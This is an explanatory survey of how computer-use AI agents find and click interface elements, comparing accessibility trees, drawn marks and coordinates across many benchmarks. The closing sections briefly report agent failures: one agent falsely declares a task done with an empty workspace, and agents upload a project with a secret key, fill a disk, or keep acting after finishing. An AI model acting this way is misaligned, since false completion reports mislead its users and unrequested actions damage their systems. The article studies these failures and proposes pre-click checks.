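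Many controls appear in the tree without a useful name. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how often Android elements that need a description have one. In a 2024 dataset, 57.3% did, including 72.3% of buttons but only 27.2% of input controls such as text fields and switches, or 31.0% if hint text counts as a name. The overall rate in a 2017 dataset was 17.7%, but the two datasets cover different apps, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Some of the unnamed elements are decorative images that need no description, so these figures somewhat overstate the problem.

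Benchmarks may understate the problem. In the 2024 dataset, the icons that people tapped while demonstrating tasks were 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions than other icons on the screens they visited. An agent tested on those demonstrations would have an easier task than one that had to use the other icons.

An agent that uses the DOM needs more than named elements. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) built 60 interface components, such as menus, date pickers and sliders, in plain HTML and again with eight popular design libraries. An agent completed 91% of the tasks with plain HTML and between 68.3% and 86.7% with the libraries. It struggled with choices that appear only after a click, controls whose role or state was unclear, and results that barely showed in the page's structure. In one set of repairs, correcting the roles and names raised success from 43% to 67%, and exposing the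 choices and state as well raised it to 90%. Gao is promoting a design system that makes these repairs, but the results fit what Vardanyan saw in practice, including well-known form builders with unnamed buttons that open date pickers. Changing only the visual style had almost no effect on the agent that used the DOM, which completed 99.5% of its tasks across 16 themes.

Sliders were especially hard. Gao's agent succeeded in 3 of 27 attempts on the nine versions of the slider. A slider is a single element in the tree, but using it means choosing a value. The agent can set Brush size to 20 only if its tools can write the value directly or move the slider with the keyboard.

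The toolbar's tree doesn't show that a pop-up covers Share, so the agent tries to click Share and the click fails. Enomoto and colleagues count such failures as "intercepted" clicks, and list separate errors for elements hidden by the page's styling and for identifiers that don't exist. These errors produce a message, so the agent can try something else. A coordinate click at Share's position would land on the pop-up without any warning.

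All the models in their error analysis had fewer intercepted clicks with HTML than with the accessibility tree. The HTML included the elements' stacking order, and the team suspects that stronger models used it to work out which element was on top. But the longer input caused other errors. The small open model gpt-oss-20b gave many more nonexistent identifiers with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while GPT-5.1 gave hardly any more.

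The DOM and accessibility tree may also not reflect the current state of a web page, according to *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind computer users. For example, search results may appear just after the program has read the tree. *Region4Web* reduces the problem of expired identifiers, described earlier, by using ones that stay the same while the page changes around them. The order of the tree can also be misleading. Vardanyan found sites that put a field's help text at the very end of the page's code, with nothing connecting it to the field.

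### One toolbar, three kinds of list

The table shows what an agent could do with each control in the toolbar. Marks from the tree use the tree's boxes, but the model receives a screenshot.

| Control | Marks from a detector | Marks from the tree | Tree as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | Works | Works | Works |
| Undo and Redo | Works if the model recognises the arrows | The same, unless the filter drops unnamed elements | Listed, but identical |
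| Pin | Probably has no mark | Works if the number doesn't hide the icon | Works |
| Brush size | Middle setting only | Middle setting only | Any setting, if the tools can write a value |
| Colour | Green only | Green only | Green only |
| Share | No mark while the pop-up covers it | Number appears on the pop-up | Listed, but the click fails |

A model that writes coordinates could in principle click every visible control here, including any point on the Colour strip. It would have to close the pop-up before clicking Share, and it could make any of the errors described in earlier sections.

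Developers often combine sources to fill the gaps. For System Settings, *ScaleCUA* adds OmniParser's boxes to the macOS tree. *Tactile* tries the tree first, then text located on the screen, and finally visual control for areas such as canvases and remote desktops. In the toolbar, an agent following this order would press Save through the tree, tell Undo from Redo by sight, and click a point on the Colour strip. The order works only if the agent can tell when the tree is misleading. Share's entry in the tree is complete and correct, so the agent has no reason to use the screenshot until a click fails.

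## Which approach does best when they are tested side by side?

Most of the models tested on web pages in 2026 did best when they chose elements from an accessibility tree and also saw a screenshot. One strong model did better with coordinates, though not on crowded pages. In 2024, when GPT-4V could barely write coordinates, that method came last by a wide margin. A fair comparison uses the same model and tasks and changes only how the model picks the element. Few studies fully do this, because an agent that picks from a list usually gets extra commands too.

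### Results from 2024

In an early comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested four ways for their web agent, SeeAct, to find the element named in GPT-4V's written plan. The table gives the share of steps on saved Mind2Web pages where both the element and the action were right. Each column covers 30 tasks.

| How the agent found the element | New tasks on familiar sites | New sites | New subject areas |
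|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V described its text and type, and a program searched for it | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4V read a number drawn on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4V chose from a text list | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A human pointed to it | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

The text list scored about twice as high as the drawn numbers. In 100 cases where GPT-4V planned the right action but failed with the drawn numbers, it made up a number for an unmarked target in 54 and gave the right element the wrong number in 46. On live websites, GPT-4V completed 34 of 90 tasks (37.8%) with the text list, compared with 46 with the human's help.

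Marks did slightly better in *VisualWebArena* (2024), a set of 910 tasks on a classified-ads site, a Reddit-style forum and a shop. A script drew a box and an identifier on every interactive element, and GPT-4V received the marked screenshot and a text list of those elements. It completed 16.4% of the tasks, compared with 15.1% when given the accessibility tree and a plain screenshot. That is about 12 more tasks, which could easily be chance. The gain was largest on the forum, where success rose from 12.4% to 17.1%, which the paper attributes to the many small images packed closely together there. The marks made almost no difference on the shop's pages, and they didn't help Gemini Pro.

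Unlike those two studies, *OSWorld* had GPT-4V write coordinates. It used 369 desktop tasks and four kinds of input. The first column shows results for GPT-4, which reads only text, instead of GPT-4V.

| Model | Tree only | Screenshot only | Tree and screenshot | Marks and a text list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 12.2% (GPT-4) | 5.3% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
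| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

GPT-4V more than doubled its score with the tree or the marks, while GPT-4o improved only with the tree. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored highest with marks, but they succeeded so rarely that a gap of two or three points means little. Adding the tree raised GPT-4V's score from 7.6% to 24.5% in everyday applications such as Chrome and the mail program Thunderbird, but lowered it from 6.0% to 4.6% in tasks that spanned several programs. All the models scored far below people with every kind of input.

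Despite these scores, *OSWorld* argued that screenshots alone should be the best setup in the long run, because they don't depend on a tree.

### The same web controls in 2026

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) is the best recent test of that prediction. It contains 2,910 short tasks built around 97 kinds of web control, such as date pickers, sliders and menus. In one task, a page shows three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The model has to filter only the Invoices table to late payments in euros and then press that table's Apply button. A program checks the final state of the page. People needed 2.7 steps per task on average, and the models were allowed 20.

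Three of the setups (accessibility tree, marks and coordinates) use the same software around the model. The tree setup includes a screenshot as well as the text.

A fourth setup uses Browser-Use, an open-source framework that combines screenshots with text from the DOM and a richer set of commands. Its results aren't directly comparable with the others because the model can perform up to four actions per turn, or 80 per task instead of 20.

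| Model | Tree and screenshot | Marks | Coordinates | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 87.0% |

Only GPT-5.4 did better with coordinates than with the tree, by 2.3 points, which is slightly more than sampling error would explain. The earlier GPT-4V and GPT-4o did less than half as well with coordinates as with the tree.

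Marks have also become less useful. Drawing numbers on the screenshot lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini by 6.8 and 2.4 points compared with sending it plain. Guan and colleagues suggest that marks help little when a model can already click well, and that they clutter the image and add a step between seeing a control and naming it. Marks raised the score of GPT-5 mini, which clicks badly, by 29.6 points.

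In SeeAct's 2024 tests, a text list beat drawn numbers, and that result has held up well. The tree with a screenshot beat marks for all six models, by 2.5 to 4.6 points for five of them and by 22.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B.

Size doesn't explain which models can do without a list. GPT-5.4 mini, a compact model, scores within two points of its tree result when it writes coordinates, while Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest open model in the test, loses 26.5 points. The amount of training in operating screens probably matters more than size, but the companies don't publish enough to confirm it. Such training isn't enough on its own. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which ByteDance trained specifically for operating screens, solved only 12.6% of the tasks with coordinates and used up all 20 steps on 87%.

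The test's design could favour either approach. Guan and colleagues ran the GPT models through OpenAI's general chat interface, not its computer-use interface, and the screenshots showed no mouse cursor, so coordinates might do better in a real product. But they built nearly all the pages with three popular component libraries, which give most controls a role and a name. Many real websites don't, which makes the accessibility tree less useful.

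### Thin wires and word buttons

Marks did much better than coordinates in *GPTNT* (June 2026), which has AI models play both roles in Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes, a game in which one player sees a bomb and another has the manual for defusing it. An appendix tests the clicking separately. The model gets an instruction such as "Click the 3rd wire" and either picks a label drawn over a control or writes coordinates.

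| Model | Labels | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.8% | 49.4% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 53.7% | 29.6% |

A mismatched coordinate frame is at least as likely to explain GPT-5.2's 4.5% as weak spatial grounding, to which *GPTNT* attributes it. GPT-5.2 stayed below 5% in ten of the game's eleven kinds of puzzle, and reached only 27% in the eleventh, which has one large button. GPT-5.4 solved 83.8% of Guan and colleagues' tasks by coordinates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could also have lost points to a mismatched frame if the provider shrank the images and the program didn't allow for it. The table therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of labels for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

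Gemini's results are more informative. It hit more than 80% of the targets by coordinates in seven of the eleven puzzles, so its coordinates must have been converted correctly. Its misses were concentrated in the three puzzles with thin wires, where it hit 11%, 30% and 37% of the targets by coordinates but 64%, 74% and 70% with labels. With labels, the model does not have to give a precise position for a wire only a few pixels wide.

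Labels did worse than coordinates on buttons with words on them. In the puzzle Who's On First, six buttons carry words such as "NEXT" and "LIKE". Gemini hit 96.3% of these by coordinates and 53.7% with labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 also did better with coordinates. The labels are letters, so models may confuse them with the words, or the labels may cover the words. In several games InternVL3.5 also mistook a label's colour for that of the control underneath and described the wrong colour to its partner.

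### Crowded pages, drags and long pages

The page, as well as the model, affects how much a model needs a list. Guan and colleagues varied how many unrelated controls surrounded the target. Averaged over the models, moderate clutter lowered success by 14.3 points with coordinates but only 0.2 with the tree. Tighter spacing lowered it by 13.6 points with coordinates and 4.5 with the tree. The clutter mostly led to clicks on the wrong element or the wrong copy of a control, which are also the most common errors on ScreenSpot-Pro.

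Clutter also changed which approach worked better for GPT-5.4. On pages without clutter, it solved 86.1% of the tasks with coordinates and 81.6% with the tree, while on moderately cluttered pages it solved 72.6% with coordinates and 82.3% with the tree. On a site with only these two kinds of page, the tree would do better overall once about a third of the pages were cluttered. In *ComponentBench*, 60% of the tasks have no clutter, so GPT-5.4's small overall lead with coordinates depends partly on the choice of pages. A dense business form is much more like the cluttered pages.

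The pixel agent in this test received plain screenshots. Zooming might have helped it, but probably only a little. In the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), zooming raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score only from 47.1% to 49.2% on UI-Vision, a test on desktop programs.

The kind of control matters as much as the crowding. The next table averages the six models.

| Kind of control | Tree and screenshot | Marks | Coordinates | Browser-Use |
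|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, links and tabs | 96.1% | 89.9% | 83.1% | 97.3% |
| Dates and times | 76.2% | 65.8% | 59.4% | 83.4% |
| Text and code editors | 67.8% | 49.7% | 46.4% | 83.6% |
| Sliders and colour pickers | 53.8% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 74.0% |
| Dragging items and resizing columns | 72.1% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 29.7% |

On sliders, the three setups score within 2.4 points of each other. Every setup lets the model find the slider, but the model then has to work out how far to drag it to reach a given value. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a meter to 42%, which a human does in one or two movements. The bar was about 100 pixels wide, so each drag overshot or fell short, and the model ran out of steps with the meter at about 28%.

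On dragging tasks, the tree setup scores more than twice as high as the marks setup, even though the model names elements by identifier in both. The tree's text may have shown which handle moves which item, information that a number on the screenshot doesn't give. Browser-Use does worst because its commands act on the DOM and can't reproduce a real drag, such as moving a card on a planning board.

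A list should also help on long pages, though none of these studies measured this separately. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how websites can identify AI agents, points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll and look again before it can choose a button further down. An agent with a tree can consider that button at once if the tree includes off-screen elements. Some trees omit them, and on a very long page the complete list may be too large to send.

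### Cost and speed

A list of screen elements adds text to every step, while a screenshot agent tends to need more steps. *SCUBA* (2025) measured both effects on 300 office tasks in Salesforce, a platform for managing customers and sales. Claude Sonnet 4 worked either in a browser, with marks and a text list taken from the DOM, or on a whole desktop with screenshots only. In a second round, the model also received written plans based on how people had done the same or similar tasks.

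| Average per task | Marks and DOM text | Screenshots only | Marks and DOM text, with plans | Screenshots only, with plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 34.7% | 27.0% | 46.2% | 47.7% |
| Time | 11.3 min | 8.0 min | 11.2 min | 7.3 min |
| Model calls | 24.1 | 35.2 | 23.9 | 32.1 |
| Tokens | 353,000 | 458,000 | 364,000 | 425,000 |
| Cost | $1.16 | $1.44 | $1.19 | $1.34 |

Without the plans, the agent with marks completed 23 more tasks. It used more tokens per call (about 14,700, compared with 13,000 with screenshots) but made fewer calls, so it cost less overall. The cost per completed task was $3.35 with marks and $5.33 with screenshots.

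With the plans, the screenshot agent caught up, and the cost per completed task came to $2.58 and $2.81. The plans mostly describe where to go and which buttons to press, which suggests the text list had been helping the model learn what the software offers, as well as where to click. *SCUBA* also found that wrong coordinates remained a problem for the screenshot agents even with the plans.

The screenshot agent made more calls but was faster in both rounds, because its calls took about 14 seconds each, against 28 for the browser agent. *SCUBA* attributes the slower calls to the model providers' response times and to the browser framework, which runs several agents per task. The frameworks also differ in their commands. The browser agent can, for instance, open a web address or pick a dropdown option directly, so the difference in success isn't due only to how the model picks elements.

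The table also leaves out the extra development work that reading the DOM required and screenshots did not. The framework's original software for reading the DOM missed some kinds of Salesforce control, which made many tasks impossible until the team rewrote it.

On the desktop, reading the tree can be slow. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed one task from each of *OSWorld*'s applications and found that including the tree usually made the task take much longer. Programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice office suite, took a long time to produce the tree, which then added as many as 10,000 tokens to every request. In the image editor GIMP, however, the tree may have helped the model finish sooner. Drawing marks on the screenshot added almost no time and helped the model finish in fewer steps.

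No single setup was fastest for every model in the web tests by Guan and colleagues. Each average time covers only the tasks that the model solved in that setup, so the researchers compare it with the time a person took on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 took 5.5 times as long as a person with coordinates, 7.9 times with the tree and 9.4 times with marks. GPT-5 mini took 21.5 times as long with coordinates and 7.2 times with the tree. Among the three matched setups, nearly every model was fastest in the one where it solved the most tasks, probably because mistakes take time to correct. GPT-5.4 mini took a little under four times as long as a person in all three.

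Developers can reduce the cost of a list of page elements by shortening it. *Beyond Pixels* (2025) tested ways of trimming the DOM while keeping its structure. With one trimmed version, the model picked the right elements in 73% of 52 test cases, 5.8 percentage points (three cases) more than with screenshots. The margin of error runs from 13.6 points worse to 26 points better, so the test doesn't show which is more accurate.

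### Mixed systems

Most agents that use a tree now also look at a screenshot, so "tree" in recent comparisons often means a mixed system. Vardanyan attributes the trend to incomplete accessibility data on many real websites. The screenshot supplies what is missing, and the tree lets the model click without writing coordinates.

Browser-Use, which adds DOM text and more commands, had the highest score for every model in *ComponentBench*. On a separate set of 912 harder tasks, its lead over coordinates grew from 9.8 to 23.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and from 8.7 to 20.1 for GPT-5.4 mini. Some of this advantage comes from the larger number of actions it allows. Browser-Use was weak at dragging, which shows that a mixed system is still limited by the commands it offers. Adding real mouse drags by coordinate could probably have prevented most of that loss.

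A system can also start from pixels and use the page's structure only when clicking fails. Anthropic recommends this for certain dropdown menus that don't appear in a screenshot of the browser's page because the operating system draws them. The model fails because it can't see the menu, though it seems to be clicking badly. It can instead use the keyboard, run some short JavaScript or change the DOM directly. Guan and colleagues' results for the plain HTML dropdown fit this explanation. The agents succeeded in only 53.1% of those tasks on average, although a person needs fewer than two steps.

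Which method a system tries first depends on what it usually works with. WebSurfer, the browsing agent in Microsoft's Magentic-One, relies on the accessibility tree, which suits ordinary web pages. Anthropic's computer use tool starts from the screenshot because it has to work in any program. OpenAI's first computer-using agent used on-screen controls even to move between pages. According to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information*, it had no navigation commands and used the browser's visible search bar and back and forward buttons.

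A strong model can now complete most tasks in a desktop benchmark from screenshots alone. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) tracks scores on a revised version of *OSWorld* and records whether each system uses the accessibility tree or writes code to act. In August, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks without either. The highest score on the board, which also includes systems that use a tree or code, was 90.2%, by Intelligence-Indeed Agent. The systems differ in other ways, so the four-point gap doesn't show how much a tree or code would help Claude Fable 5, but it is much smaller than the improvement GPT-4V got from the tree in 2024.

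None of the matched comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5.4's results suggest that such models would do well with coordinates on simple pages, but it is unclear whether they would still need a list of elements on crowded ones.

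## How much do misplaced clicks cost an agent?

GPT-6 Astra misses 7.3% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. An agent that missed that often would seldom finish a long task if every miss were fatal. The chance that n clicks all succeed, counting a repaired miss as a success, is

P = (1 − m(1 − r))ⁿ,

where m is the share of clicks that miss and r is the share of misses that the agent notices and repairs. With m at 0.073 and no repairs, 20 clicks all succeed about 22% of the time. If the agent repairs half of its misses, this rises to about 48%. To get through 20 clicks 90% of the time, it would have to repair 93% of them.

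Agents complete far more tasks than they would if every misplaced click were fatal. Claude Opus 4.8 hits 82.3% of ScreenSpot-Pro's targets without tools and completes 83.5% of the tasks in the revised version of *OSWorld*. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports that those older tasks take about 30 steps on average. In the runs analysed on the new benchmark, clicks made up 27% of the actions, and most of the rest were terminal commands, keyboard shortcuts and waiting. If the older tasks have a similar mix, each needs about eight clicks, and at 82.3% accuracy all eight would succeed only 21% of the time without repairs. To complete 83.5% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 can leave at most about 2% of its misplaced clicks uncorrected, as a share of all clicks, even if nothing else goes wrong.

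Most targets in ordinary software are larger and more familiar than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, which explains part of the gap. Misses also cluster, while the formula treats every click as independent. Suppose 100 tasks of 20 clicks contain 146 misses. If the misses are scattered at random, they spoil about 78 tasks. If they come in runs of ten, because the agent keeps missing the same awkward icon, they spoil about 15. Clustered misses are harder to recover from, though, since an agent that tries the same icon again will probably miss it again.

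Some misses leave the screen unchanged, and the agent loses only a step if it notices. In the *ConClick* tests, 12% to 26% of misses landed on the background, depending on the dataset, and some of the others must have landed on harmless text.

### Location errors in recorded runs

In *MatToolBench*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on materials science software, such as programs that analyse X-ray measurements. On the 100 tasks that required working through a program's interface, no model completed more than 25%. The team then read through runs by one of the models, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8, and found at least one location error in about 30% of them. The agent corrected itself in half of the runs with such errors.

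Location errors therefore ruined about 15% of the runs. Doubao-seed-1-8 completed 24% of the tasks, so perfect clicking would have raised its success rate to at most 39%, and probably less, because some of the ruined runs would have failed anyway. The 30% is a rough figure for one model, and the team doesn't say how many runs it read. The runs averaged 39 steps, so if the errors were independent, there was less than one location error per hundred steps. The true rate may be higher, because people reading the runs probably overlook small slips that the agent fixes at once.

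In one of the ruined runs, the agent was trying to arrange two spectra for comparison but kept clicking toolbar icons that looked like the right one, and each miss opened another data grid. By step 40 there were 19 grids, and the agent ran out of steps without selecting both spectra.

Other runs failed even though the agent could click accurately. In one, it declared the task finished after six steps, with the workspace still empty, because it mistook a tab that the program highlights by default for a sign of success. Not knowing the software hurt results even more. Wu and colleagues normally gave the models a few lines of advice about each program, such as to close a start-up dialog that accepts only reference files. Without this advice, Doubao-seed-1-8 completed only one of 20 tasks in the program JADE, down from five.

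*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* compares location errors with other causes of failure. An AI judge read GPT-5.4-mini's runs on 316 *OSWorld* tasks and labeled each failed task with every cause that applied, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The paper also tests whether the agent did better when it could look up screenshots from a public collection of recorded computer tasks, either whole or cropped to the relevant part. In the last column, the agent also had a narrower search for relevant examples and a program that looks for mistakes.

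| Share of all tasks | No memory | Whole screenshots | Crops | Crops, narrower search and error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 18.3% | 20.4% | 25.8% | 27.2% |
| Planning error | 82.6% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 67.1% |
| Misread screen | 73.1% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 32.3% |
| Didn't find a hidden command | 67.1% | 78.8% | 60.3% | 52.5% |
| Location error | 27.5% | 36.1% | 32.1% | 22.5% |

Location errors were the least common kind of error in every column. Whole screenshots made them more frequent, but the agent still completed about seven more tasks, a small gain that could be due to chance.

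The ranking was different on WebForge, a set of browser tasks. Of the 50 sampled tasks, 70% had a location error and only 8% involved a hidden command. The researchers attribute this to crowded pages with many small targets. GPT-5.4-mini completed just one of the 50 tasks, so most of them probably had several problems.

The error labels understate the role of misplaced clicks in two ways. First, clicks on the wrong element, the larger group of misses on ScreenSpot-Pro, are labeled as planning or reading errors. Second, a missed click can cause another kind of error. In a task that involved streaming a video in the VLC media player, the agent opened the right dialog, missed the Play button and assumed that the video was playing. The missed click caused that false assumption, which is a planning error.

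### Clinical software, scored to the first miss

*MedSPOT* comes close to the assumption that any miss fails the whole task. Its 216 tasks, such as opening a scan or changing its contrast, cover ten medical imaging programs. Each task takes two or three clicks on recorded screenshots, and scoring stops at the first miss.

Qwen3-VL-8B hit the first target in 63.0% of the tasks and completed 35.0% of them. If it had missed each later target at the same rate, independently of its other misses, it would have completed about 28%. Either its misses are concentrated in certain tasks, or later steps such as pressing OK in a dialog are easier than the first. GUI-Actor completed 28.0% with one guess at each click, like the other models. Its 43.5%, the highest published score, is not comparable because it had five guesses at each click.

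The researchers assign each failed task one of six error categories, applied in order of priority. The counts below are for Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5.

| Category | Definition | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | The answer contains no usable coordinates | 21 | 0 |
| Small target | The target covers less than 0.04% of the screen | 18 | 27 |
| Near miss | The click is just outside the target, or within 3% of the screen's diagonal from its centre | 6 | 3 |
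| Edge bias | The click is within 5% of an edge of the screen | 16 | 13 |
| Toolbar confusion | The click is in the top 12% of the screen | 40 | 97 |
| Far miss | Any other miss | 35 | 67 |

Near misses are rare, even though the definition includes clicks up to 66 pixels from the target's centre on a 1920 by 1080 screen. So, except on the tiny targets, most of these misplaced clicks went to a different part of the screen.

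GPT-5 completed only 2.8% of the tasks, but mismatched coordinates probably explain much of that. The researchers sent full-size screenshots and read the model's answers as pixel coordinates on those screenshots. If OpenAI shrank the images, many clicks would have shifted into the top 12% of the screen and been counted as toolbar confusion.

Stopping at the first miss penalizes agents that can recover, as *MedSPOT* acknowledges. But the recorded screenshots make the test easier than real use in one way, because they all show the program in a clean default state. In a live program, a wrong click can leave a dialog covering the next button.

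### Is location still what limits agents?

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The score gives partial credit for each of about 27 checkpoints per task and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. The share of tasks that GPT-6 Astra completes in full must be lower. On Steel.dev's *osworld 2* leaderboard, an agent called Simular Sai has a partial score of 73.0% and completed 28% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% and completed 41.7%, but on modified tasks with modified grading.

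Models have improved less on computer-use tasks than at clicking accurately. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, misses on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by two thirds, from 23.1% to 7.3%, but the points lost on *OSWorld 2.0* fell by only a fifth, from 34.3 to 27.4. GPT-6 Astra also improved in many other ways, so more accurate clicks can account for only part of the gain on *OSWorld 2.0*.

Agents can also avoid difficult clicks. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work on *OSWorld 2.0* through code, programming interfaces and files instead of the visible screen. It and the other models tested in June failed mostly because they lost track of the task. In one example, a chat message changed the rules for a purchase order while the agent was working, and the agent kept following the old ones. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) similarly lists business rules, multi-step workflows and checking finished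 work as the next things to train.

For the strongest models, locating screen elements is therefore no longer the main limit on long office tasks. It still matters a great deal for smaller models and on pages as crowded as those in WebForge. Newer whole-task scores don't show how much it matters for the latest models. Snorkel AI, which publishes benchmark rankings, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% on Agents' Last Exam, but only about a third of that test's public tasks mainly use graphical software.

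A model that locates an element correctly can still miss it if the screen changes between the screenshot and the click. In one *OSWorld 2.0* booking task, the agent finds the close button on a moving promotional pop-up, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives. Six of the 108 tasks involve such moving or changing screens.

### Harmless and harmful misses

Task scores don't show the consequences of each misplaced click. A click on blank space wastes one step, and a click that opens the wrong menu wastes a few. A wrong toggle is worse because it can change a setting without any message, and the agent may never return to that page. Deletions sometimes have an undo command or a confirmation dialog, but an agent that hit Delete while aiming for Save may treat the dialog as part of saving and confirm the deletion. A payment may be impossible to reverse.

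None of these studies reports a rate for harmful misses. The damage described in *OSWorld 2.0* came from actions the agents intended, such as uploading a project with a secret key still in it or filling the remaining disk space with audio files. Among strong models, bad judgement may therefore be a bigger danger than misplaced clicks, although researchers looking for risky decisions could easily overlook a stray click.

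The simplest check is to take a new screenshot after each click and compare it with what should have happened. This check would have shown that VLC was not playing. It works only if the agent examines the screenshot critically, and the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing errors.

Checking the screen after every action also takes time. When Claude Opus 4.8 could send several actions at once, it averaged nearly five actions per look at the screen. It completed 22 of the 108 tasks with batching and 20 when it acted one step at a time, so looking less often did no measurable harm. But if the first click in a batch misses, the remaining actions run on a screen the agent didn't expect. It makes sense to batch actions that are easy to undo, such as filling in a form, and to look again before pressing Submit.

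A screenshot taken after the click can't prevent a mistaken payment, so risky clicks need a check beforehand. On a web page, the program can look up which element is under the chosen point and stop if the element's name doesn't match the agent's plan. Without a DOM or accessibility tree, it can mark the point on the screenshot and ask a model whether the mark is on the right control. It is better to use a different model from the one that chose the point, because small models in the RegionFocus tests accepted many of their own wrong answers. The check has to include the position, because a reviewer that reads only the words "click Save" will approve a click that lands on Delete.

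The error detector in the memory experiment also works before the click, checking recent screenshots and the proposed action and blocking the action if the agent seems to have gone wrong. The evidence for it is weak. Together with the narrower search, it raised completed tasks by only 1.4 points over crops alone, or about four tasks, although location errors fell by 9.6 points.

OpenAI's Auto-review is a separate reviewer that can refuse an agent's actions. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, it cut the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the test's tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates don't measure how many stray clicks a reviewer would catch.

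Agents should also stop when the work is done, because each extra click could change something by accident. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with about nine dependent parts each, Claude Opus 5 sometimes continued for more than 50 steps after completing every part. For scientific software, where a wrong setting can affect published data without anyone noticing, Wu and colleagues recommend that a person review the results before anyone uses them.
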